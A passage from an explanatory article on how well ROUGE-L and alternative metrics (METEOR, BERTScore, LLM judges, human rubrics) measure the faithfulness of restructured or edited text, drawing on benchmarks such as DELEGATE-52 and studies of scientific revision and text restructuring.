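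A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, so scrambled text has many chunks and receives a larger penalty. The first factor gives recall nine times the weight of precision.

In A, "price" matches "cost" because Open English Wordnet lists them as synonyms. "Passed" doesn't match "approved" because HyperDic, an online version of such a dictionary, lists "pass" under *approve* as a broader term, not a synonym. Ten matches in seven chunks give A a score of 0.62. (Pairing the two instances of "the" the other way would give five chunks and 0.70.) Only about 0.05 of the improvement comes from the synonym, and most of the rest comes from METEOR's tolerance of reordering.

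With METEOR, B stays at 0.92. C falls to 0.56, below A, which is an improvement. D rises to 0.97, because METEOR gives precision so little weight that an invented sentence barely lowers the score. That weighting is wrong for measuring faithfulness. METEOR was also no better than ROUGE-L on the scrambled pairs, with an AUC of 0.532.

Word vectors replace the dictionary with a measure of similarity. Each vector is a list of numbers that a program learns from the contexts in which a word appears, so words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Ng and Abrecht (2015), in *Better Summarization Evaluation with Word Embeddings for ROUGE*, used these vectors to give partial credit to pairs such as "It is raining heavily" and "It is pouring". Their version of ROUGE scores two words by the product of their vectors, instead of giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. On summaries from 51 systems, this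 raised ROUGE-1's rank correlation with a human-assisted content score from 0.909 to 0.914, but lowered the correlation for ROUGE-SU4, which counts pairs of words with gaps between them, from 0.894 to 0.881. Ng and Abrecht note that those systems mostly copied sentences, so the test included little paraphrase.

For B, the repair makes things worse. Opposites appear in nearly the same contexts, as Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, explain. In one widely used set of vectors the nearest neighbour of "east" was "west", and "inexpensive" was among the nearest to "expensive". *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) still treats this as a core difficulty, with hot and cold water as its example. If the similarity of "approved" and "rejected" is $s$, an LCS with partial credit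 gives B a score of

$$\frac{12+s}{13}$$

With $s$ at 0.6, for instance, B rises from 0.92 to 0.97. To correct this, Mrkšić and colleagues use lists of known opposites to push the words' vectors apart until their similarity is about zero, which returns B to 0.92.

Newer metrics compute each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. BERTScore, one of these metrics, pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text. Its AUC fell from 0.761 on ordinary question pairs to 0.685 on the scrambled ones, a much smaller drop than ROUGE-L's. However, *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) tested whether such metrics score a paraphrase with little shared wording above a non-paraphrase with a lot, and concluded that shared wording could still skew their scores.

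Automatic scores can still miss changed facts. Moskvina, Kotnis and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes a Good Paraphrase*, scored pairs of similar sentences from German news. In one pair, the damage changed from several hundred euros to a million, and BERTScore gave it 0.83, the same score it gave a sound paraphrase about Volkswagen. Linguists rated the similarity of content at 0.10 for the first pair and 0.95 for the second. Moskvina and colleagues had added a separate check that compared numbers, dates and names, but it depended on software to find them, and it gave full marks to the million-euro pair and to another in which a fire moved from Thursday evening to Monday evening.

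The last repair adds references without changing the matching rule. Rudd and colleagues recommend several well-written references for each answer. Under Lin's definition, a rewrite's score is the highest it gets against any of them. Suppose someone writes a second faithful version of the committee text: "The plan, priced at 40 million dollars, was approved by the committee on Monday." A now scores 0.67 against that version, a big improvement, but it still ranks last. B keeps its 0.92 against the original source, because adding a reference can't lower the best score.

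With two references, Lin's original package averages the two scores instead of taking the maximum. This lowers B to 0.65, but it also lowers A to 0.47, and even a word-for-word copy of the source gets only 0.69.

| Method | A (faithful) | B (reversed) | C (omission) | D (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| With stemming | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| With a perfect synonym dictionary | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
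| METEOR | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| With word vectors | higher | higher | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Best of two references | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

None of these repairs catches B, because they all count extra matches to give faithful wording more credit. Catching B would require a heavier penalty for one particular mismatch. A word-matching score can deduct at most the credit for one word when it reaches "rejected", and plain ROUGE-L already does that.

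Such repairs are still in use. *Not All Is Lost* (2026), for example, reports a version of ROUGE that gives paraphrases partial credit. Another approach is to ask a language model about the two sentences. In *Paraphrase Generation Evaluation Powered by an LLM* (2025), Lemesle, Chevelu and colleagues derived a score from the probabilities a model assigns, and found that it depended much less on shared wording than the usual measures do.

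### What the score still shows

ROUGE-L is more useful for detecting large deletions. If recall is 0.95, a long section is very unlikely to be missing. Low recall is ambiguous, as the merged sentence showed, but comparing it with ROUGE-1 recall helps. A has a ROUGE-L recall of 0.31 and a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.69, so many of the words that seem to be missing have only moved. For C both figures are 0.54, which suggests a deletion. ROUGE-1 recall is less reliable for long texts, because chance matches between common words can hide a missing paragraph.

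ROUGE-L also shows copying. A model that returns the text unchanged gets a perfect score on a source-based faithfulness check, but a ROUGE-L close to 1 shows that it has barely changed the text. *Mask-to-Correct+* (2026), a system that corrects false claims, ranks possible corrections partly by ROUGE-L, but only to favour those that change the original claim least. A separate model judges whether they are true. Precision and recall help distinguish a partial copy like C, where only recall is low, from a copy with additions like D, where only precision is low.

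For a lightly edited text, the LCS itself is more useful than its length. A text comparison tool can mark the words outside it, which are the ones that changed. In B it would mark "approved" and "rejected", and a reader would see the problem at once. In A it would mark most of the text, so the reader would still have to compare the meaning of the two versions.

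## How well ROUGE-L agrees with more careful judgement

The committee example shows that ROUGE-L can rank a false rewrite above a faithful one, but not how often this happens with real model output. To measure this, researchers score many outputs with both ROUGE-L and a slower method they trust more, then compare the results.

The summarisation studies described earlier found very different correlations, but they tested different things. Ng and Abrecht found a correlation of 0.909 when comparing whole systems on how much important content they covered, while Maynez and colleagues found 0.16 when comparing single summaries on faithfulness. Checking a restructured text is more like the faithfulness test, although restructured texts are much longer than the summaries.

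### Documents edited and then restored

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Microsoft researchers released in April 2026, measures how much of a document stays intact after a language model makes a long series of edits. It covers 52 document types, including recipes, accounting ledgers, program code and music notation. Writing a correct answer for every edit would require experts in every field, so the researchers paired each edit with an instruction that reverses it.

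For example, one instruction might tell the model to split an expense ledger by category, and another, in a fresh session, to merge the parts back into one ledger. If the model makes no mistakes, the original ledger returns. Where an edit would destroy information, such as the original order of the entries, the model also has to save that information in a separate file. With a source $s$, a model $M$, an editing instruction $x^{\rightarrow}$ and its reversal $x^{\leftarrow}$, one round trip is

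$$t = M(s;\, x^{\rightarrow}) \qquad \hat{s} = M(t;\, x^{\leftarrow}) \qquad \text{score} = \text{sim}(s, \hat{s})$$

To calculate the similarity, the researchers wrote a parser for each kind of document. Each parser breaks a document into its parts, such as a recipe's ingredients and steps, and compares them with the parts of the original, ignoring differences in layout.

Nineteen models each made ten round trips, or 20 edits, on documents of about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). By the end, the three strongest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip and 71.5% after ten, while GPT 4o finished at 14.7%. The tested version of GPT 4o dates from November 2024 and GPT 5.4 from March 2026, so later models may well do better. For every model, more than 80% of the loss came from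 single round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points.

Microsoft Research's May 2026 follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that commercial systems can reduce such losses with verification steps and specialised tools. Losses also varied by document type, averaging below 1% for Python code. These caveats limit how far the 25% figure applies to everyday use, but they matter less for testing metrics, which requires only documents with a known amount of damage.

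For that test, the researchers calculated how well several general-purpose metrics agreed with the parsers' scores on 9,851 restored documents, spread evenly across subjects and levels of damage. Any metric can give a low score to a document that stops halfway, so they also reported results for a harder subset of about 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original's.

| Method | Rank correlation, all documents | Rank correlation, similar length |
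|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 as judge | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | about 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 | 0.28 |

On the full set, ROUGE-L did almost as well as GPT 5.4 and better than GPT 5 Nano, a smaller judge whose correlation was 0.53. Much of ROUGE-L's success came from differences in length. On the harder subset, the squared correlation, which is the share of variation that two rankings have in common, is about 16% for ROUGE-L and 22% for GPT 5.4. Neither is good enough to decide whether a particular document is sound.

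BERTScore's low figures are partly an artefact of its input limit. The version tested processes only the first 512 tokens, and most of the documents had 2,000 to 5,000, so it usually scored no more than the first quarter of the text. The figures are therefore weak evidence that BERTScore is worse than ROUGE-L on texts within that limit.

The metrics also made different kinds of errors. ROUGE-L tended to raise false alarms, giving low scores to documents that the parsers rated highly, because the model had changed the surface of the text but not its content. LLM judges, which are language models prompted to score a text, tended to miss serious errors and give high scores to documents that looked right.

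For restructured text, the correlation would probably be lower than 0.40. A perfectly restored document matches its source word for word and gets a ROUGE-L of 1, but a faithful restructured text scores lower against its source because restructuring moves and rewords material. The sample also contained as many ruined documents as nearly perfect ones, and these are easier to tell apart than a strong model's rewrites would be.

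Agreement with a parser also doesn't guarantee agreement with people. The researchers tested their parsers by removing parts of a document and checking that the score fell in proportion. This is a good test for omissions, but it doesn't show whether a parser detects a wrong value in the parts that remain. Some of the disagreement between the parsers and GPT 5.4 could be due to parser errors.

### From deleted content to wrong content

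The researchers also measured how much of the damage came from missing content and how much from content that was present but wrong. They did this for the 38 kinds of document whose parts they could usefully count. If the source has $n_{\text{ref}}$ parts, the restored document has $n_{\text{gen}}$ and the score is $s$, then

$$\text{coverage} = \min\left(\frac{n_{\text{gen}}}{n_{\text{ref}}},\, 1\right) \qquad \text{deletion} = 1 - \text{coverage} \qquad \text{corruption} = \text{coverage} - s$$

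If a ledger has 20 entries and the model returns 18 of them with a score of 0.70, the two missing entries account for 0.10 of the 0.30 loss, and corruption in the returned entries accounts for the other 0.20.

Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. These figures may understate deletion, because the method can't detect a deleted entry if the model invents another in its place. The gap was smaller when the researchers instead labelled individual failures by type, with deletion making up 43% of GPT 4o's failures and 28% of Claude 4.6 Opus's.

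This shift makes ROUGE-L less useful as models improve. In a 400-word ledger with 20 entries of 20 words each, deleting two entries lowers recall to 0.90, but putting a wrong amount in two entries lowers it only to 0.995. A newer model that makes the second error instead of the first gets a higher ROUGE-L score, even though just as many entries are bad.

Not every restructuring system has reached this point. In the sample from the Munich radiology archive, omission was still the most common main error. Before relying on recall to find problems, an evaluator should read a few dozen rewrites and count the errors of each kind.

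### Short answers with a pass mark

Some evaluations use ROUGE-L to pass or fail each output. *The Illusion of Progress* examined this practice in question answering, where a common rule is to count an answer as a hallucination if its ROUGE-L F1 against a reference answer is below 0.3. Three annotators labelled 200 answers that the model Mistral 7B gave to questions from Google searches. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.799, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers.

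Precision here means the share of rejected answers that people also considered wrong, and recall means the share of wrong answers that the method rejected. ROUGE-L had a precision of 0.401 and the LLM judge 0.736, while both had a recall of 0.957. For 200 answers, only one set of counts fits these figures:

| Method | Answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers missed |
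|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L below 0.3 | 167 | 67 | 100 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 91 | 67 | 24 | 3 |

People judged 130 of the answers correct, but ROUGE-L rejected 100 of those. Calculated from the same counts, kappa with the human labels is 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for the judge, which matches the published agreement scores.

The paper describes this result inconsistently. The abstract says ROUGE has high recall and very low precision, but the results section says it has high precision and misses many hallucinations. The numbers support the abstract, since ROUGE-L missed only 3 of the 70 wrong answers.

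ROUGE's most common error was penalising correct answers for their length. When the reference answer is just "1813", the answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 and fails. False answers can also pass, as when "23 episodes" scores 0.50 against the correct "24 episodes". Across all the answers Mistral gave to this set of questions without seeing example answers, answer length alone predicted the ROUGE result with an AUC of 0.934, but the LLM judge's verdict with an AUC of only 0.634.

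The researchers deliberately included cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the 200 answers were not a representative sample. This selection exaggerates the difference between the two methods, so 0.401 is not an estimate of ROUGE-L's precision on ordinary answers. The methods must have agreed on some of the 200 answers, although an appendix implies that they never did. If they had always disagreed, exactly one of them would have rejected each wrong answer, and their recall figures would add up to 1 instead of 1.91.

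Part of the problem is the cut-off. Without one, ROUGE was fairly good at separating answers the LLM judge accepted from those it rejected, with an AUC between 0.825 and 0.921 depending on the model and prompt. This was better than BERTScore in all four settings and better than all four alternative metrics in three of them. The reference answers were only a few words long, so correct but wordy answers would score low, while wrong ones often scored zero. A lower cut-off would probably have rejected fewer correct answers.

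Restructured text is usually about as long as its source, so this length penalty should affect it less. But a ROUGE-L pass mark chosen for light edits would reject faithful rewrites that change the structure.

### Revised scientific paragraphs

Revising a paragraph is closer to restructuring than answering a question is. Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, used 258 paragraphs from scientific articles, each with two revision instructions, from an existing dataset called ParaRev. Six models produced revisions, and ten researchers compared 1,548 pairs of them. For each pair, the researchers said whether the revisions followed the instruction, which were acceptable and which they would prefer in their own paper.

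Jourdan and colleagues calculated ROUGE-L against the revision the article's authors had made, so this is a reference-based test. The test also measures preference, which is broader than faithfulness, because a reader may prefer a fluent revision without noticing a small change in meaning. People also often disagreed. On the 129 pairs that two people labelled, kappa was 0.55 for whether a revision was acceptable and 0.33 for preference.

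| Method | Pairs where it agreed with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges choosing between two revisions | 56.4% | 0.247 |
| BERTScore | 44.5% | 0.034 |
| ROUGE-L | 41.4% | −0.013 |

People chose a winner in about 85% of pairs and called the rest ties. Picking one of the two revisions at random every time would agree with them in about 43% of pairs, slightly more often than ROUGE-L did. The LLM judges did much better, although their kappa was below the kappa of 0.33 between two people.

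ROUGE-L did badly partly because it favoured revisions that changed little. Jourdan and colleagues found that the original paragraphs, with no edits, scored 78.3 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, while the best model's revisions scored 69.5.

ROUGE-L and similar metrics picked the acceptable revision more often than the LLM judges did in one group, the 214 pairs where both revisions followed the instruction but people found only one acceptable. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that this is because the metrics had the authors' own revision to compare with. An evaluator who has only the source would lose that advantage. The judges did best on the 530 pairs where only one revision followed the instruction, choosing correctly in 82% of them. No method did well on the 575 pairs where both revisions were acceptable.

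### Ranking systems instead of single outputs

ROUGE-L still has practical advantages. It costs almost nothing to run, and the same texts and settings always produce the same score. In the DELEGATE-52 comparison, GPT 5.4 cost four to five dollars per thousand judgements, which is affordable for a few hundred rewrites but expensive for millions.

Its defenders also argue that a metric can be unreliable for single outputs and still rank systems correctly. Output-level correlation compares scores for individual texts, while system-level correlation first averages each system's scores over many texts. Averaging helps if the metric's errors are random, because they then cancel out. Write the score of system $i$ on text $j$ as

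$$M_{ij} = q_i + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the system's quality, $b_i$ is the effect of its writing style on the metric, and $e_{ij}$ is random error with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging over $n$ independent texts gives

$$\bar{M}_i = q_i + b_i + \bar{e}_i \qquad \text{Var}(\bar{e}_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

With a thousand texts, the random error almost disappears, but a model that habitually rewords more will still get lower ROUGE-L scores. Adding more texts doesn't reduce this effect of style.

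The results from Jourdan and colleagues make it possible to test this. Edit distance here is the average number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original paragraph into the revision:

| Model | ROUGE-L | Comparisons in which people preferred it | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5 | 52.1% | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 68.2 | 58.3% | 197 |
| CoEdIT-XL | 67.5 | 3.3% | 191 |
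| Llama 3 70B | 65.6 | 53.7% | 235 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.1 | 46.1% | 270 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.8 | 42.8% | 343 |

The rank correlation between ROUGE-L and human preference is 0.43. With only six models, a random order would do at least that well about one time in five. The ROUGE-L ranking has a correlation of 0.94 with a ranking of the models by how little they changed the text. The clearest error in the ROUGE-L ranking is placing CoEdIT-XL third, when people ranked it last by a wide margin. That model mostly corrected grammar and typing errors, and sometimes deleted too much.

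Without CoEdIT-XL, the correlation between ROUGE-L and human preference rises to 0.70, which gives the argument for ROUGE some support. The LLM judges did better on individual pairs but ranked the systems less well. Their correlation with human preference is 0.14 for all six models and −0.50 without CoEdIT-XL. They put CoEdIT-XL last, as people did, but put Mistral 7B first. Since Mistral 7B made the most changes, Jourdan and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may favour heavy revision. Five or six models are too few to settle which method ranks systems better, but the results show that a method can judge single outputs well and still rank systems poorly.

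The question-answering data provide another test, with far more texts behind each average. *The Illusion of Progress* reports the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each with and without example answers in the prompt. That makes four systems on each of three sets of more than 3,600 questions. Here ROUGE-L is compared with the LLM judge, since people labelled only the small sample.

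| Questions | Rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the LLM judge |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.40 |
| NQ-Open | −0.40 |
| SQuAD | −0.80 |

ROUGE-L ranked Llama with example answers first on all three sets. The judge ranked it last on NQ-Open and SQuAD, partly because Llama refused to answer hundreds of questions. The examples also encouraged short answers, which ROUGE-L rewards. For Mistral on NQ-Open, adding examples raised the share of answers that ROUGE-L accepted from 7.8% to 20.9%, while the share the judge accepted fell from 39.0% to 35.8%. Averaging over thousands of answers removed the random error but not the effect of style.

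ROUGE-L is therefore safest for comparing systems that edit in similar ways, such as two versions of one model with the same prompt and output template. If one system splits sentences or moves paragraphs much more often than the other, the other may get a higher ROUGE-L score only because it edits less.

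## A rubric in use: completeness, factuality and anti-hallucination

Liu and colleagues, whose method sorts a text into topic, aspects and details, scored the same restructured texts with both ROUGE-L and a human rubric. The team, from Zhejiang University and Alibaba Cloud, published the full rubric, so readers can check what each score means.

Liu and colleagues published their study in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The models they tested are several generations old, so the scores don't show how well current models restructure text. The evaluation method is less dated. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that word-overlap scores such as ROUGE were still common, usually alongside newer measures. The papers typically didn't specify which quality a score was meant to capture.

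### Five systems and 200 passages

Liu and colleagues call the three layers of a restructured text the scope, the aspects and the descriptions. The scope is a short phrase, and the descriptions are full sentences. In one example from the prompt, a text on preventing disease in rice seedlings, the aspects are choosing healthy seeds, disinfecting them and dealing with diseased straw. The descriptions include the doses and soaking times.

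Qwen-max, a commercial Alibaba model with over 200 billion parameters, restructured text using a prompt with two worked examples. Because commercial models are slow and expensive and may expose private data, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, Qwen-7B and LLaMA2-7B, on about 22,000 of Qwen-max's outputs. For comparison, they prompted both small models without this fine-tuning. All five systems restructured the same 200 passages.

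All five systems had a ROUGE-L recall between 0.56 and 0.63 and a precision between 0.66 and 0.72 when their rewrites were compared with the source. Liu and colleagues thought these scores reflected quality poorly because models reword the text they restructure, as in the "They adopt ROUGE" example, so they used human evaluation to get a result they could trust.

Seventeen annotators from an Alibaba labelling platform scored the 1,000 outputs from 0 to 5 on completeness, factuality and anti-hallucination. They needed no subject expertise because they were comparing two texts, not checking facts about the world. The total payment was 2,000 yuan, or two yuan per output. The Wikipedia passages in the collection were 1,000 to 3,000 tokens long, so that rate leaves little time to compare the texts sentence by sentence.

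The account of the human evaluation doesn't include the number of people who scored each output or an agreement figure. Without an agreement figure, a reader can't tell whether two annotators would have given the same output the same score.

### What each score means

The anchors, slightly condensed, are:

| Score | Completeness | Factuality | Anti-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Core content largely present; two or three descriptive clauses or adverbials may be missing | Clear, standard structure with suitable granularity | Consistent with the source, no fabrication |
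| 4 | 20% of sentences missing, or no introductory and concluding overview | Hierarchy present with minor formatting faults; an occasional subsection has one description or more than seven | Faithful overall, with a few expanded sentences that are not in the source |
| 3 | Considerable omissions, or 40% of sentences missing from each paragraph | Missing numbers, overlong aspect names, very short descriptions, or all sentences under one aspect | Considerable fabrication, such as long passages of added suggestions |
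| 2 | More than half of the sentences missing | Basic structure present, but numbering often missing and hierarchy not followed | Severe repetition or meaningless phrases |
| 1 | Only a few key words or sentences left | Chaotic, with no hierarchy | Essentially nonsense, with a few words or phrases from the source |
| 0 | Empty or completely hallucinated | Same | Same |

The completeness anchors measure how much text is missing, regardless of its importance. A rewrite that leaves out "except during pregnancy" from a page about a drug has lost only three words and can still score 5 out of 5. A score of 4 allows a fifth of the sentences to be missing, even though Liu and colleagues told the models not to remove any descriptive segment.

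Checking a text fact by fact measures omission much more finely than the 0–5 rubric does, and it identifies what is missing. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) had a model reorganise 48 model cards, which are documents that describe machine-learning models, to fit a standard template. They split each original card into a checklist of single facts and looked for each one in the new version. The median checklist had 69 items, and the median share missing was 4.5%. On a 69-item card that is about three facts, and the rubric could easily still give the card a 5.

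The anchors for the "factuality" column describe layout and granularity, and none mentions a fact. The study's main text defines the dimension as accurate division into the three layers, which is closer to what the anchors describe, but the results table shows only the word "factuality". In one of the prompt's examples, a line numbered 3.3 appears between 2.2 and 2.3. An annotator following the anchors would probably take off a point for factuality, although every fact is right. The anchors deal with numbering, length and the number of sentences per aspect, so the column doesn't clearly cover content filed in the wrong place either. Toma and colleagues checked placement separately and found misplaced content in 1.9% of sections and subsections.

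Mislabelled dimensions are hard to detect in most published evaluations. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) cites a review of 165 papers that contained 478 questions about text quality. The papers didn't define the criterion for more than half of the questions and didn't report the exact wording for 65%. Liu and colleagues were unusually open by comparison, and the mismatch is visible only because they printed their anchors.

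The anti-hallucination anchors describe a growing amount of invented material from 5 to 3, but repetition and nonsense at 2 and 1. A very repetitive rewrite that invents nothing therefore fits a 2, which is lower than the 3 for a fluent rewrite with long invented passages. The anchor for 1 also overlaps with completeness, because it describes a text that keeps only a few words of its source.

### A reversed decision fits no anchor

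The four rewrites of the committee example show where the rubric improves on ROUGE-L and where it doesn't. The source was "The committee approved the plan on Monday. It will cost 40 million dollars." Applying the anchors gives:

| Rewrite | ROUGE-L F1 | Completeness | Anti-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reworded and faithful | 0.28 | 5 | 5 |
| B, decision reversed | 0.92 | 5 | No anchor fits |
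| C, cost omitted | 0.70 | Between 2 and 3 | 5 |
| D, reaction added | 0.87 | 5 | 4 |

Factuality is not in the table because it would depend only on how each rewrite was laid out. The rubric works well for A, C and D. The faithful rewrite gets full marks, the omission lowers completeness, and the addition lowers anti-hallucination.

B covers the same points as the source in the same number of sentences, so it is complete. It can't get 5 for anti-hallucination, because "rejected" is inconsistent with "approved". The anchor for 4 describes expanded sentences and the one for 3 describes large invented sections, so neither fits a single wrong word. The instructions don't settle which score to give, so one annotator might choose 4 because only one word is wrong, and another might choose 2 because the rewrite reports the opposite of what happened.

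If annotators settle on 4 for a reversed decision, a system that reversed a decision in 20 of the 200 passages would lose only 0.10 points from its average. That is about the gap between Qwen-max (4.57) and the fine-tuned Qwen-7B (4.48) on this dimension.

The study's own sample outputs contain distortions. One source passage warns that Facebook's share price could "go down as fast as they went up". The fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B changed this warning about losses into a remark about gains: "gains can be just as quick as they were achieved". Liu and colleagues present that output as a success. Their fine-tuned Qwen-7B kept the warning but replaced the opinion that the shares were overpriced with a garbled remark about "the materiality of its assets".

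A separate label for distortion closes this gap. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a check in which judge models labelled each selected statement as fully preserved, partially preserved, omitted or distorted in a reconstructed text. B's first sentence would be "distorted". Three independent annotations of each text agreed closely, with a kappa between 0.844 and 0.867 for each pair. All three came from the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the kappa shows how consistently the model applied the labels, not whether people would have agreed with it.

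### The results table

Liu and colleagues published these averages. The second-to-last column shows the change in a question-answering score when another model works from the restructured text, and the last column shows BERTScore, the metric based on word vectors.

| System | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L precision | Completeness | Factuality | Anti-hallucination | Question answering | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
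| Qwen-max, prompted | 0.63 | 0.68 | 4.58 | 4.49 | 4.57 | +3.3 | 0.31 |
| Qwen-7B, prompted | 0.56 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 3.67 | 3.96 | −0.1 | 0.22 |
| LLaMA2-7B, prompted | 0.61 | 0.72 | 4.09 | 3.98 | 4.12 | +0.3 | 0.24 |
| Qwen-7B, fine-tuned | 0.63 | 0.67 | 4.41 | 4.36 | 4.48 | +3.6 | 0.31 |
| LLaMA2-7B, fine-tuned | 0.61 | 0.66 | 4.37 | 4.38 | 4.36 | +2.8 | 0.30 |

If a completeness score of 5 means no loss and scores between the anchors mean proportional losses, Qwen-max left out about 8% of sentences and the prompted Qwen-7B about 25%.

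The study's main claim is that the fine-tuned models inherit 97% of Qwen-max's ability to restructure text. This figure seems to be a ratio of average scores. Across the three dimensions, Qwen-max averages 4.55, the fine-tuned Qwen-7B 4.42 and the fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B 4.37, which gives 97% and 96%. But the same calculation gives 89% for the prompted LLaMA2-7B and 84% for the prompted Qwen-7B, which Liu and colleagues describe as failing at the task. An output can lose a fifth of the text and still score four points, so expressing scores as a percentage of the top system's score makes every system look close to it.

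The clearest evidence against ROUGE-L is in the two LLaMA2-7B rows. Fine-tuning raised the human ratings for completeness by 0.28 points, factuality by 0.40 and anti-hallucination by 0.24. ROUGE-L recall stayed at 0.61 and precision fell from 0.72 to 0.66, so anyone choosing by ROUGE-L would have picked the version without fine-tuning, which people rated lower.

The prompted LLaMA2-7B had the highest ROUGE-L precision of the five systems but ranked fourth in every column of human scores. Its output for the Facebook sample suggests why. Three of the four descriptive sentences copy the source almost word for word, which raises precision. One copied fragment, "Remember MySpace?", means little on its own under a heading about usage and trends. The output also leaves out the point that Facebook sells nothing tangible, and precision doesn't measure omissions.

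### Correlations from five systems

The published averages are enough to calculate how closely each automatic measure followed the human scores. Pearson's coefficient is the usual choice for averages like these. Unlike Spearman's, it uses the values themselves and not their ranks. For $n$ systems with metric scores $x_i$ and human scores $y_i$,

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

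| Measure | Completeness | Factuality | Anti-hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ROUGE-L precision | −0.19 | −0.27 | −0.29 |
| BERTScore | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

With only five systems, this result is not safe evidence for ROUGE-L recall or against ROUGE-L precision. Recall appears to do well, which is surprising given that Liu and colleagues had dismissed ROUGE-L. Precision appears to do badly, although it should fall when a model invents content and so rise with anti-hallucination.

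An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With $n = 5$, the interval for the correlation between recall and completeness runs from 0.24 to 0.995. For precision and anti-hallucination it runs from −0.93 to 0.80, so the correlation could be negative or positive. The interval for BERTScore and completeness starts at 0.50 and overlaps almost entirely with the one for recall, so the table doesn't show that BERTScore is the better measure.

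Removing a single system also changes the correlations. Without the prompted Qwen-7B, the correlation between recall and completeness drops from 0.93 to 0.75. Without the prompted LLaMA2-7B, the one that copied, the correlation between precision and anti-hallucination rises from −0.29 to 0.32.

Machine translation researchers have found the same problem in larger samples. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) re-examined the scores from a 2019 translation competition. For German to English, the correlation between the metric BLEU and human scores was 1 across the systems ranked second to fifth, but −1 across the top four. For English to German, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 across 22 systems, but −0.01 without the two that were much worse than the rest.

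The five systems are not independent of each other. The two fine-tuned models learned from Qwen-max's outputs, so these three systems restructure text in much the same way, and they score between 4.36 and 4.58. The prompted small models form a second group, scoring between 3.67 and 4.12. Any measure that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with the human scores. For example, a label that is 1 for Qwen-max and the models that learned from it, and 0 for the others, uses no information about the text, but it correlates with completeness at 0.90 and with anti-hallucination at 0.93. ROUGE-L recall does no better overall, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.90 respectively.

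The three columns of human scores also correlate with each other at 0.97 to 0.99, so a measure that correlates strongly with one must correlate strongly with the others. ROUGE-L recall has a correlation of 0.90 with factuality, even though that column concerns numbering and granularity, which recall can't measure. Its correlation of 0.93 with completeness is therefore poor evidence that it measures completeness in particular.

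The columns may be so similar because weak models failed in all three ways, losing content, breaking the format and adding material of their own. The prompted Qwen-7B did all three on the Facebook passage, where it dropped the advice on valuation techniques and appended a long note about its own answer. Annotators may also have formed one overall impression and used it for all three scores. The instructions encouraged this by first asking whether the output was sufficiently "good" and then presenting the three dimensions as a clarification of that word. Scores for individual outputs would help distinguish the two explanations, because an output with a large omission and no additions should score low in only one column.

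The five systems support only fairly modest conclusions. ROUGE-L recall ranked the worst system last, clearly below the others. This agrees with earlier work, reviewed in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025), in which word-overlap metrics identified poor systems but struggled to tell medium-quality outputs from good ones. One example in the table is also enough to show that a system can have high ROUGE-L precision and low human scores. The table can't show whether a difference of 0.02 in either figure is meaningful. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly found that, for summaries, the improvements papers commonly report may not reliably predict human judgement.

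### Testing the rewrites on another task

Liu and colleagues restructured texts mainly to help other models, so they also tested whether the restructured texts helped a separate model, LLaMA2-7B, answer questions about scientific papers from the Qasper dataset. With the original papers, LLaMA2-7B scored an F1 of 19.6 out of 100 against the reference answers. The question-answering column above shows how much each system's restructured version raised or lowered that score.

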